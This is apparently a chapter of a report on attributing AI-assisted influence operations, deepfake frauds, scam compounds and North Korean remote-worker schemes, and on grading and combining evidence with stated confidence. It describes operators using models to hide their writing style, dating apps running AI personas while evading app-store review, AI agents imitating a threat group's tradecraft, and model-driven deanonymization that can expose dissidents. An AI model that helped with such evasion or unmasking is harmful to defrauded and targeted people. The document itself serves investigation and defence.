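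OpenAI did not establish who sponsored the campaign. A government, a contractor or a wealthy sympathiser could have paid for it, and the instruction to hide Russian habits would make sense for any of them. A few real people in Israel also seem to have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. They could have been partners or known nothing about the operators in Russia.

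### When two operations overlap

Investigators often try to identify the sponsor of a new influence operation by connecting it to one whose sponsor they know. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) shows how much this method depends on the kind of overlap between the two operations.

An X account in a campaign against US tariffs posted images of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, that accounts from an earlier Chinese operation had also shared. OpenAI judged that the shared images were not enough to link the two operations. Anyone can copy an image, and two groups that support China may choose the same one.

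OpenAI was more willing to connect the tariff campaign to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data. Those accounts repeatedly reposted the campaign's posts. Accounts from both groups also quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. All the accounts quoting it seemed fake; they were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. OpenAI concluded only that they were likely part of the same network.

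Some of the tariff campaign's operators used terms common in China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to. It judged that the operators of a separate campaign against data centres were probably employees of a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. OpenAI needs data centres and was a target of the false claims, so it gains if people associate criticism of data centres with China. It does acknowledge in its report that concerns about electricity prices are legitimate, and says that neither campaign appeared to gain much genuine engagement.

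Even a strong link between accounts may identify only a supplier, not the sponsor. EEAS found one network of bots on X that boosted both the Chinese-aligned Spamouflage and the pro-Russian Operation Overload. The bots seemed to work from lists of posts, which suggests that both operations hired the same service. An analyst who assumed that shared bots meant a shared sponsor would have wrongly treated the two as one operation.

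Logs can provide a much stronger link. In its February report, OpenAI described a user connected to Rybar, a large pro-Russian Telegram network, who generated seven posts with a single prompt. Six X accounts with no declared connection to Rybar then published six of them. Coincidence cannot plausibly explain the match. But OpenAI could not see how the text reached the accounts, so Rybar may have run the accounts, supplied them with the text or sold it to them.

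The same user had ChatGPT translate a list of services that Rybar could offer and edit what seemed to be a proposal for election interference in Africa. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. These documents suggest that Rybar wanted paying clients, but they do not show that anyone accepted the offer. OpenAI found no activity on the ground in Africa that matched the proposal.

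### Storm-1516

Storm-1516, a Russian operation active since 2023, uses AI to produce videos and clone voices. In a typical case, a supposed whistle-blower posts a video on a new channel, and fake news sites and paid influencers spread the story. EEAS counted 453 of its websites in five networks created in 2025, and found that its content usually got between 5,000 and 4 million views. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), US Vice President JD Vance repeated one of its stories.

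Investigators have tried to identify Storm-1516's sponsor in several ways. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) recounts that Microsoft described the operation as a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg "troll factory" of the late businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. At the end of 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation, and its director, Valery Korovin. The Treasury said the centre had directed and paid for deepfakes and disinformation about candidates in the 2024 US election, with direction and money from the GRU.

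VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, published its own investigation of 77 operations in May 2025. It named John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Russia, and people from the circles of Prigozhin and the nationalist thinker Alexander Dugin. It also gathered information on Yuri Khoroshenky, whom others had publicly accused of financing and coordinating Storm-1516. It called him a "potential officer" of the GRU's Unit 29155, which carried out the WhisperGate attack on Ukraine. VIGINUM wrote only that the US sanctions could indicate that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise may be responsible for Storm-1516's content.

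VIGINUM concluded that the activity met the criteria for foreign digital interference. It did not have to prove which Russian agency was in charge, because the French definition also covers foreign non-state groups. The French Foreign Ministry was less cautious. Its statement *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025), published alongside the investigation, said Russia had created Storm-1516 as part of its information war. Judging the strength of the evidence therefore requires reading VIGINUM's wording as well as the ministry's.

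In December 2025, the EU sanctioned Dougan for running a network of fake websites. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* reports that Russia gave Dougan a state medal the same month, ostensibly for a "fight in the information war". The medal is evidence that the Russian state approved of Dougan's work, but it does not prove that the state ordered it.

Three months later, EEAS still described Storm-1516 as "non-attributed" and Russia-aligned. This is consistent with the sanctions, because the EU can sanction one person for running websites without establishing who directs the whole operation. EEAS also treats Storm-1516 as a cluster of activity, separate from whoever is behind it.

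The most detailed claims about money came from a Bloomberg investigation in April 2026. The Ukrainian Week's account says that, according to research by Ukrainian intelligence, Unit 29155 paid for the operation's servers and the AI tools that produced its videos. It names Oleg Kushnir as the unit's head and says Khoroshenky coordinated with Ember Bear, the hacking group Microsoft calls Cadet Blizzard.

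These accounts can all be true, since former troll-factory staff could produce the material while Dougan ran websites and the GRU paid. But they are not fully independent, because VIGINUM drew on the US sanctions and on earlier public accusations. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in exposing the GRU, although that does not make its intelligence wrong. The evidence that Storm-1516 serves Russian state interests is strong. The claim that Unit 29155 finances it is credible, but the public cannot check the payment records that would settle it. In July 2026, DFRLab was still referring to a "suspected" GRU officer.

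### Identifying people by their writing

An operator's own prose can sometimes identify them. Stylometry, the study of writing style, measures habits that writers seldom notice, such as how often they use "which" or where they put commas. An analyst compares these habits in an anonymous text with those in samples from known people. The method works best with long texts and a short list of suspects that includes the real author.

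An operator who has a model write everything leaves few traces of such habits. Some operators also try to hide the model's style. The user behind the Godsin articles asked for text in the style of a human journalist and without em dashes, which many readers associate with AI. In an article published in Ghana, somebody had deleted the dashes, leaving garbled sentences. Such slips can suggest that an operator used AI, but they rarely identify the operator. Two unrelated operations that use the same model may also sound alike, so a similar style is weak evidence that they have the same author.

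Models imitate a particular person better in some kinds of writing than in others. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could copy the style of more than 400 real writers from a few samples each. The models came fairly close in news articles and emails but struggled with blogs and forum posts. An attacker who wants to frame someone is therefore more likely to succeed with a fake email than with years of fake forum comments.

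Language models can also help investigators match anonymous writing to a person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) had models extract identifying details from posts, search for similar profiles and compare the best candidates. In the most successful test, the method found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none of them at the same 90% accuracy.

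This method uses what people write about as well as how they write, so rewriting a post in a neutral style does little to hide its author if it still mentions their profession, home town and unusual hobby. But even in that test, one proposed match in ten was wrong, and the share could be higher in a real investigation if the operator's own profile is not among those searched. A match is therefore a reason to look for payments, logins or other independent evidence before naming anyone.

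The method also works less well on influence operations than on ordinary anonymous accounts. If a model invents a nurse in Ohio and writes all the nurse's posts, the personal details lead to nobody, or to an uninvolved real nurse. A dissident who has written honestly for years about work and family is easier to find, and governments that harass dissidents can use the same technique.

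## Tracing AI-assisted fraud to the people behind it

Unlike people who run influence operations, fraudsters have to collect money from their targets, so payments and the identities used to receive them are usually the best evidence of who is behind a fraud. The victim first needs to stop the payment, and for that the bank needs an account number but doesn't need to know who committed the fraud.

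In March 2025, the finance director of a multinational company in Singapore joined a Zoom call with deepfakes of its chief executive and others. The next day, he sent more than $499,000 to a local company's account. When the fraudsters asked for another $1.4 million on 27 March, he realised it was a scam and alerted his bank, HSBC. By 28 March, police in Hong Kong had blocked about $494,000 that had moved there, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025). Singapore's police seized the remaining $5,000 or so, and did not name a suspect when they announced the recovery.

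### Following the money

Suppose a fraudster uses the database stolen in Rotterdam to find one of the freight company's customers, an importer in Ghent. The importer's bookkeeper gets a call in her director's voice, telling her to pay €80,000 to release a container. She pays, and the police start their investigation with the call.

The caller's number is the first lead, and a stronger one than the cloned voice, because investigators can rarely tell which tool made the voice. But phone numbers often lead abroad. In *LCQ17*, an exchange published by the Hong Kong government, the legislator Kingsley Wong says that many of the unknown accounts adding residents to suspicious chat groups have overseas numbers.

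The next lead is the bank account that received the money, but its holder is often a money mule, someone who lends or sells an account to criminals. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that gangs recruit mules with fake job advertisements offering quick cash. It adds that about 65% of those arrested were aged 31 to 64, and that many of them had low incomes or no job.

Police can arrest many money mules without reaching the people who recruited them. Ma's *Hong Kong police arrest 71 over stooge accounts* describes a two-week crackdown on people operating accounts that had received money from 69 cases. In the largest case, a company director sent HK$134 million to criminals posing as her chief executive.

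Some account holders have done nothing wrong. Lo reports in *13 arrested over HK$113 million laundered using government’s ‘iAM Smart’ app* that a gang advertised cleaning jobs and allegedly used applicants' digital identities to move money through accounts in their names. Other gangs invent or steal the holder's identity. Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2026), reports that one group tried more than 200 times to open accounts with forged identity cards. Criminals have also used deepfakes to pass banks' identity checks.

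Investigators need to find out who controlled an account used in a fraud, as well as whose name was on it. If a bank's login records show that one phone was used to log in to six accounts in six different names, the phone's user probably controlled all six.

In the Ghent case, the mule buys cryptocurrency and sends it to an address that a recruiter supplied. Most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public ledger, which shows the amount, the time and the two addresses but no names. Analysts look for addresses with the same owner. For example, if a Bitcoin payment draws on several addresses, one person usually controls them all, because spending from each address requires its own key.

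Pooling victims' money makes its path ambiguous. Suppose the address receives the importer's €80,000 and €320,000 from other victims, then sends €100,000 to each of four new addresses. Nobody can tell which of the four received the importer's money. An analyst can assign a fifth of each payment to the importer, but only by accounting convention. The pooling is still useful evidence that the same operation defrauded all of these victims.

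Investigators can use the trail to identify someone when the money reaches an exchange that checks its customers' identities, but that customer may be another mule. A fraudster can also sell the cryptocurrency to an informal broker for cash, and the only record may then be a message on the broker's phone.

Finding the organisers means finding out who instructed the mules, who paid the staff and who kept the profits. The times in this table are rough, because they depend on the country, the urgency and how willing the company is to help.

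| Stage | Most useful records | Who holds them | Rough time to obtain them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Subscriber details, sign-up data, logins | Telephone company or platform | Days to weeks at home, often months from abroad |
| Receiving account | Next destination of the money | Bank | Hours to days if banks and police cooperate |
| Receiving account | Identity documents, full transaction history | Bank | Days to weeks at home, often months from abroad |
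| Cryptocurrency path | Transfers between addresses | Anyone, from the public ledger | Minutes to look up, days or weeks to analyse |
| Cash-out | Customer's identity, withdrawals | Exchange or broker | Days to months, or never if a broker keeps no records |
| Organisers | Instructions, payrolls, profit shares | The organisers themselves, sometimes a model provider | Often months or years, usually after a raid or an arrest |

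Fraudsters can send money through several countries in an afternoon, while a formal request for records may take months in each one. Police may therefore trace the money within a day but after a year still not know who sent it.

### The Arup case

The best-known deepfake fraud remains unsolved. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received an email about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the chief financial officer. The employee suspected a scam but joined a video call on which every other participant was fake. The employee then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, according to the South China Morning Post. The transfers totalled HK$200 million, or about $25 million. Police heard about the fraud on 29 January, Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reports, after all the money had gone.

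The call was probably less sophisticated than it sounds. In *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, Hong Kong's security secretary said police believed the fraudsters had made a recording from public videos of the executive. There was no real conversation, and the fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by instant message.

Investigators can trace little from a recording made on the fraudsters' own computer. In the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), Arup's chief information officer says that the fraudsters did not compromise any of the company's systems, so investigators had no break-in to trace either. He later made a deepfake of himself with open-source software in about 45 minutes. It wasn't very convincing, but it suggests that investigators can rule out few suspects for lacking the ability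 to make one.

The five bank accounts were probably the best lead. They were all in Hong Kong, but that is weak evidence of where the fraudsters were. Dorsey & Whitney, a law firm, explains that fraudsters favour the city because they can easily send money on to mainland China, where many of them operate and victims have little chance of recovering it. Arup's money may have taken that route, but the police's description of the case doesn't cover who held the five accounts or where the money went next.

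Saunders Law's *Who Is Liable In A Workplace Deepfake Fraud Incident?* reports that almost two years after the Arup fraud, police had announced no arrests and the culprits remained unidentified. The article describes them as "overseas", which is a reasonable guess, but gives no evidence for the location. It also mentions eight arrests in April 2025 over "related" deepfake schemes, in which suspects used lost identity cards to open bank accounts. The similarity in method doesn't connect those suspects to the Arup fraud.

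Hong Kong's police have solved deepfake cases when the organisers were within reach. In August 2023, they arrested nine people, including the alleged mastermind of a gang that used face-swapping software to apply for loans in other people's names. The loans came to HK$200,000, a thousandth of Arup's loss. The Standard reports that police also arrested 31 people over a deepfake romance scam that had taken HK$34 million. The scam operated from two offices in the city's Kowloon Bay district, so police could seize phones and computers when they arrested the suspects.

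Police statistics give little idea of how often deepfake fraud goes unsolved. Figures published by the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2026) show no deepfake-related scams among 11,565 technology crimes from January to May 2026. Such scams may have become rare there, but police can count a deepfake only if somebody recognises it.

### Two scams that used ChatGPT

OpenAI's investigators could read some fraudsters' working conversations, which revealed much more about how the fraudsters organised themselves than the finished recording that the Arup investigators had. In February 2026, OpenAI described two scams that it judged "very likely" to have originated in Cambodia.

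Date Bait targeted young men in Indonesia. Social media ads for a fake dating service, Klub Romantis, led them to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot sent them to Telegram, where workers using ChatGPT persuaded them to pay for a series of "missions". The scammers called the last and largest payment the "kill".

The conversations revealed a workplace with a "Lead Generation" department, a "Reception Team" and a "Supervisor Team". ChatGPT translated messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. It also wrote daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to them and the estimated amount the scammers would take. A few users said they worked in scams in Cambodia, and one gave "scammer" as their occupation when asking for tax advice.

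People asking about tax have little reason to invent that job, so the admission is good evidence about that user. It is weaker evidence about the whole network, since the people using the other accounts could have been elsewhere. The supervisors' language doesn't establish their nationality or location. OpenAI had more evidence about how the operation was structured than about who owned it, and it named no company, building or manager.

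Investigators could learn more from the scammers' own sales records. Each victim arrived on Telegram through a link with a tracking code, so victims with the same code probably came through the same advertisement or recruiter. The victims paid by bank transfer or digital wallet. If police matched the payments in the daily reports with bank records, they could find the receiving accounts and perhaps the people who withdrew the money.

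False Witness targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers posed as lawyers from at least six fake firms and as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and offered to recover the losses for a fee. They used the same invented lawyers at several firms, which is good evidence that the firms belonged to one operation. They also asked victims to pay in cryptocurrency and send a screenshot of the confirmation. The screenshot may show the receiving address, so a victim who kept it may have a starting point for tracing the money.

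OpenAI did not describe any False Witness user admitting to being in Cambodia, so readers have less basis for judging whether the operation was there. The losses are uncertain in both cases. The Date Bait conversations suggested hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify these figures.

### People forced to run scams

A person who types a scammer's messages may also be a victim. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia lure people with offers of ordinary jobs, take their passports and force them to defraud strangers, often under threat of violence. In 2023, the UN human rights office cited estimates that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be in this position. For public reporting on Cambodian scam operations, OpenAI cites an Amnesty International report about slavery and torture in the country's scam compounds.

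An investigator can correctly identify the person using an account and still be wrong about who is responsible for the fraud. A scam worker's face may be on the video call and their phone number on the Telegram account, while the organisers appear nowhere in the conversation. If the worker is a trafficking victim, publishing their name could lead to their prosecution or to punishment by the people holding them.

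Conversations with an AI model can provide some evidence of coercion. A worker might ask for a translation of a message about a confiscated passport, a debt to the employer or a fine for missing a target. But a worker whose supervisor reads every message is unlikely to write about any of this, so the absence of such requests doesn't mean the worker is free to leave. The Date Bait user's tax question suggests that the user expected to keep some income, but it doesn't show whether others working nearby were coerced.

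Translated instructions are more useful for separating supervisors from workers, because they show who gives and who receives orders. Some workers start under coercion and later recruit or supervise others, so a job title does not show whether someone joined willingly either.

Tracing the money is usually a better way to find the organisers, since a captive worker seldom controls the wallets that receive the victims' money. US prosecutors pursued an alleged organiser in the Prince Group case, accusing the chairman of a Cambodian conglomerate of running forced-labour scam compounds. Investigators who have identified only the person at the keyboard should say so and leave open whether that person took part willingly.

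### The fake dating apps

GTG-15001, the dating-app network in Anthropic's September 2026 report, also put workers between the organisers and the victims. The China-based studio behind it ran more than 20 apps, aimed at users in the United States. About three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas using Claude, and the rest belonged to real people the studio recruited as gig workers.

The workers made live video calls and followed users on social media, which convinced suspicious users that the app was genuine. A second AI model suggested replies, and the worker tapped one to send it. A victim who reported the face on a video call would identify a real person, but that person may not have written any of the messages and probably did not plan the fraud.

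Investigators could not identify the deception from Claude's conversations alone, because the studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app. They also had to know that the studio advertised its matches as human and charged users to keep talking to them. Anthropic got this wider context partly from the developers' documents, which described how the apps hid features from Apple's and Google's reviewers.

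One hidden feature sent payments to outside processors through a browser inside the app, and the studio could switch this feature off remotely during a review. Those processors should know which merchant received the money, and the app stores should know whom they paid for purchases made through the stores. The studio also paid its workers for each message, call and follow, so its payroll could also help identify its owners.

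Anthropic published the apps' names, several web domains and a server address, and gave Apple and Google the identities of the publishers in their stores. It did not publicly name the studio or any person, but it banned accounts belonging to the studio's employees, so it may know more about them than it has published.

### North Korean remote workers

Investigators have traced some remote workers who use false identities to the North Korean state. The workers get jobs at foreign companies under other people's names, and their wages help fund North Korea's government and its weapons programmes.

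Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how some of them asked Claude to invent careers for them, prepare them for interviews and write their code. One asked what a colleague meant by "we had our first picnic of the season". About 80% of their use was consistent with already holding jobs. Anthropic concluded that they could not do basic technical work without AI, but people also ask for help with work they could do slowly by themselves, so the requests alone may not show this.

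None of these questions would identify a user as North Korean, since many honest employees ask similar ones. The evidence of nationality came from outside the conversations. Anthropic first found the accounts through public reporting, then found more by exchanging information privately with other organisations.

Much of the tracing starts with a laptop delivery. A company usually sends a new remote employee a laptop, and a worker who claims to live in the United States needs an American address to receive it. A helper at that address accepts the laptop, connects it to the internet and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad. A house with many such laptops is called a laptop farm.

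Several companies sent laptops for an employee called "Andrew M." to Matthew Knoot's homes in Nashville. The US Department of Justice says a North Korean used them from China while appearing to work in Nashville. Fortune (2025) reports that at the home of another helper, Christina Chapman, investigators photographed laptops labeled with the employer and stolen identity for each one. Investigators could use those labels to ask each employer for its payroll and login records.

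Signs of fraud appear when several employers compare records and find that their employees share an address, a bank account or an identity. A single employer might see nothing odd about an address in Nashville. The US Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes one scheme that used the identities of at least 80 Americans to get work at more than 100 companies.

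However, a reused identity may lead only to its supplier. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, sold stolen identities to North Korean workers, who used them to get jobs at 40 companies, according to the US Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. Two workers who bought identities from him may not have known each other.

Wages link the American address to the people abroad. In a case the US Department of Justice (2026) prosecuted in Georgia, most of the money appears to have gone to the workers overseas. Wages also create tax records. In the Knoot case, most or all of the pay, more than $250,000, was falsely reported to the US tax authorities. A person whose identity a worker has stolen may first learn of it from a tax bill.

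Once investigators have identified a worker as North Korean, linking the fraud to the state is unusually easy. North Korea decides who may work abroad and takes most of what they earn, so one of its citizens could hardly hold such a job for years without official approval. Investigators could not make the same inference about a Russian or Chinese freelancer. Because of this state control, the North Korean workers themselves may have had little choice.

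The public can verify much more about the American side of these cases than the North Korean side. Didenko pleaded guilty, and courts have sentenced several American helpers. One indictment names two North Koreans, Jin Sung-il and Pak Jin-Song, but a court will test the evidence against them only if they stand trial.

Even the American end of a scheme can be unclear at first. In September 2026, US authorities raided more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. The Justice Department also charged 14 people over a scheme that earned $3 million from 70 employers. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) treats the raids and the charges as part of the same operation, but *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that the department did not answer when asked whether the arrests and the raids were connected.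 Until it does, it is unclear whether the seized laptops are evidence against the people charged.

One job can involve several offences, and each requires different evidence. Lying about who will do the work is fraud, even if the work is good. Paying a North Korean worker can breach sanctions even if the employer does so unknowingly, so investigators have to establish where the worker came from or where the money went. Installing remote-access software without permission and using it to enter a company's network is an intrusion, whether or not the worker steals anything.

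A helper may know about the fraud without knowing that North Korea is behind it. The owner of the company Taggcar supplied workers to American businesses and hosted their laptops in New York. The US Department of Justice says he knew that the workers were abroad and using false or stolen identities. That connects him to the fraud but doesn't establish that he knew which country they worked for.

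## Combining the evidence and stating confidence

Investigators usually end up with many clues, none of which settles who was responsible. A careful analyst lists the rival explanations, grades each source and each piece of evidence, and considers how likely that evidence would be if each explanation were true. The analyst then checks whether the clues are independent and states the conclusion with a likelihood and a confidence level.

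Suppose the Rotterdam freight company and the Antwerp insurer turn out to be two victims in a series of intrusions at shipping businesses. Some of the evidence points to group A, which investigators already track. The attacker could also be another group that rented the same servers, a criminal who wants to sell the data, a group nobody has identified yet, or someone imitating group A. The imitator belongs on the list of suspects even if it seems improbable. Kaspersky exposed the false flag in Olympic Destroyer by checking whether the best clue fitted the rest of the program.

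ODNI's standards require US intelligence analysts to assess plausible alternatives. Analysts must also state any assumption a judgement depends on and, where appropriate, what new information would change the judgement. They should not avoid a difficult judgement just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

### Grading the evidence

In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an attribution framework that grades evidence with the Admiralty System. Each source gets a letter, from A for fully reliable to E for unreliable, or F if its reliability can't be judged. Each piece of information gets a number, from 1 for independently confirmed to 5 for improbable, or 6 if there is no basis for a grade. Sources and information are graded separately because a reliable source can pass on a doubtful claim.

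Unit 42 normally gives an IP address a grade of 4, "doubtfully true", because one address can host many unrelated services and soon pass to a different user. An analyst can raise the grade, for example if the address is written into malware that is communicating with it during an active case.

In a worked example, Unit 42 linked a spying program called Bookworm to Stately Taurus, a Chinese espionage group. Much of the evidence connects Bookworm to another program, ToneShell, which Unit 42 had seen only this group use.

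| Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|
| Bookworm and ToneShell contain the same folder path from a programmer's computer | A2 |
| Both programs used the same two IP addresses | A4 |
| Public reports describe a misspelled web address path that also appears in another of the group's programs | C3 |
| Both programs hide instructions using the same publicly available code | A5 |

A proprietary formula turned the grades into a score of 58.4. Unit 42 counts anything above 32 as high confidence.

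The folder path is good evidence, especially because the two programs were built only eight weeks apart. But the A5 grade shows a problem with the scoring. Unit 42 saw the hiding technique in its own data, so the observation was not improbable. It gave the technique a 5 because other attackers can use the same code. The number therefore mixes whether a clue is true with how much it helps identify the attacker. Outsiders also can't check whether the formula counts related clues twice. The score of 58.4 is not a probability, and nobody can compare it with another company's "high confidence".

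The attribution also depends heavily on the assumption that only Stately Taurus uses ToneShell. Unit 42 used the overlaps to attribute attacks going back nine years. If another group turned out to have ToneShell, many of those attributions would need to be reassessed.

### From cluster to named group

Unit 42's framework has three stages, which make it harder to name a group too early. An activity cluster usually needs at least two related events, such as two banks receiving the same malicious file. Analysts normally observe a cluster for at least six months and look for details such as unusual server settings before making it a temporary group. A named group requires high confidence, several reliable sources and multiple pieces of evidence for each corner of the Diamond Model. A review board checks the findings before each promotion.

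Some of the framework's assumptions fit human attackers better than AI agents. It treats file fingerprints as fairly lasting and a sudden change in methods as a possible sign of a second attacker. If a group has a model rewrite its malware for every victim, the file fingerprints will differ each time, and the group can switch methods overnight by editing a prompt.

### Working out the odds

Grades do not tell an analyst how far a clue should change a judgement. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, does. In its odds form, it says:

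*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if group A is responsible, divided by the probability of seeing it if somebody else is. A clue that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the probability that group A is responsible.

Suppose investigators start with odds of 1 to 4 that group A was responsible, perhaps because it carried out about a fifth of similar attacks in the past. They then find servers that group A used before, activity during its usual working hours, code comments in its usual language and its distinctive tradecraft.

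| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds for group A | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Shared servers | 10 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| Working hours | 2 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| Language in code comments | 1.5 | 7.5 to 1 | 88% |
| Distinctive tradecraft | 6 | 45 to 1 | 98% |

Balassone and colleagues' experiment showed that AI agents can now imitate much of a group's public profile, so a ratio of only 1.5 may be appropriate for tradecraft. With that ratio, the final odds are 11.25 to 1, a probability of about 92%.

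Now suppose the working hours and the language both come from one file on the attacker's server. If somebody planted the file, both clues are false, so the analyst shouldn't multiply them as if they were independent. Counting the hours but not the language gives odds of 7.5 to 1, or 88%. The probability that group A is innocent rises from about 2% to 12%, although investigators still have all four clues.

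### What analysts can estimate

These figures are illustrative. Real analysts can seldom justify a ratio of 6 over one of 4, but they can get a rough idea of how common a clue is. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) reports that 79 of the 152 groups in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue had tricked victims into opening a malicious file. If all 79 did so in every attack, finding this technique would multiply the odds that any one of them was responsible by only about 1.9.

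Only 34% of the ATT&CK groups had a technique that no other group in the catalogue used. For software, the figure was 73%, but it fell to 24% in the larger Malpedia catalogue. After Saha and colleagues combined both catalogues and added more techniques and the software flaws that groups exploited, 64% of groups still had nothing unique. Even the unique items may look unique only because analysts have not yet reported other groups using them.

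Studying more attacks does not necessarily help identify the attacker. *ARCANE* (Weinberg, 2026) simulated 96 campaigns by eight state-backed groups and used Bayes' rule to combine evidence from earlier campaigns. This method identified the right group 31% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A simpler method was right 43% of the time, though the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. Campaigns by different groups were almost as similar (0.80 on average, where 1 means identical) as campaigns by the same group (0.85). The simulated data did not include the choice of victims.

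A likelihood ratio also depends on how much weight the analyst gives each rival explanation, as *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2016) explains. Suppose the shared servers would turn up 60% of the time if either group A or an imitator were responsible, and 3% of the time if anyone else were. The ratio is about 10 if the imitator gets 5% of the weight, but about 4 if it gets 20%. Analysts can't look up the right weight, because records don't identify successful false flags.

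A skilled imitator could also fake all four clues at once. In the example, group A starts at 20%. If an imitator accounts for 5% of the remaining 80%, it starts at 4%, so group A is five times as likely. If both would leave exactly the same clues, that ratio stays fixed, and the probability for group A cannot rise above five in six, or 83%, however many matching clues investigators collect. To raise it further, they need evidence that an imitator could not easily produce, such as intercepted messages or a model provider's logs.

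A rough calculation is still useful. Analysts who disagree about an attribution can use it to find out whether they differ on the starting odds, the server evidence or the chance of a false flag, and then look for more evidence on that point.

### Putting the judgement into words

Percentages can make a judgement look more precise than it is, so intelligence agencies usually publish words instead. ODNI sets a percentage range for each term. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the UK government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), does the same for Britain.

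| US term | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
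| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to under 100% |

The US and UK scales differ most in the middle. A 42% probability is "unlikely" on the US scale but a "realistic possibility" on the UK scale, which sounds much more worrying. The UK scale also has gaps, so an analyst who estimates 92% has to decide whether "highly likely" or "almost certain" is closer.

Confidence is harder to standardise. The US standard, as amended in 2022, still does not define high, moderate or low confidence. Researchers at the National Intelligence University found that US agencies all gave most weight to the quality of sources, but only some considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Many reports seemed to default to "moderate" confidence.

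The researchers also gave an example of a combination that makes no sense, in which an analyst judges an invasion "almost certain" but has low confidence in that judgement. Weak evidence can leave an analyst near even odds, but it rarely justifies near certainty. A reader who sees this combination in an attribution should ask what the certainty is based on.

British analysts following guidance from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) rate confidence by the information they have, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex or changeable the situation is. They also explain what lowered the rating and, where appropriate, what would raise it. Under PHIA's analytical standards, a report should also include contradictory information if it significantly affects the judgement.

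For the shipping intrusions, analysts following the US rules might write:

> Group A very likely carried out these intrusions. We have moderate confidence in this judgement because our own data show the shared servers, but we have only one source for the working hours. We assume that group A still controls the servers, and evidence that another group rented them would lower our estimate. We have not established who, if anyone, directed or paid group A.

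The last sentence keeps readers from mistaking a judgement about a group for one about a state. Whether "very likely" is enough confidence depends on what the reader intends to do.

### Common errors

Analysts often mistakenly count a single source several times. Suppose three companies each publish a report naming group A, and an analyst gives each report a likelihood ratio of 10. Prior odds of 1 to 4 then become 250 to 1. If two of the companies relied on the third's report, the correct odds are 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71%. The analyst may also have wrongly raised the evidence to grade 1, which requires independent confirmation. Before combining reports, analysts should find out which ones contain new evidence.

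Treating a language as a nationality is another mistake. Russian comments in code raise the odds for every suspect who writes Russian, wherever they live. If all the remaining suspects write Russian, the comments have a likelihood ratio of about 1. The same is true of working hours when all the suspects live in the same time zone.

Analysts also make mistakes when they infer who was responsible for an attack from who benefits. A ministry could use stolen shipping data, but so could a competitor, a smuggler or a thief looking for valuable cargo. A strong interest in the data is a reason to add someone to the list of suspects, and perhaps to raise their starting odds. Analysts should not count that interest again as evidence from the attack.

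A label can also stay in use after the evidence no longer supports it. Adamov and Carlsson (2025), in *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate*, recall that they and the security company ESET attributed WhisperGate to Sandworm. Later evidence pointed instead to Ember Bear, the group Microsoft calls Cadet Blizzard. If a database still lists WhisperGate under Sandworm, Ember Bear's next attack will look more like Sandworm's work than it should. Analysts can avoid this by recording the evidence behind each label and reviewing the label when that evidence changes. ODNI's standards require analysts to say how a major judgement differs from earlier ones.

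### Language models as analysts

*Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) argues that attribution methods go largely unused because few people have the necessary expertise, and that AI agents could help fill the gap. Agents can read more than people can and don't lose concentration, which is a good reason to use them to read and sort evidence. But tests of how well they judge evidence have been much less encouraging.

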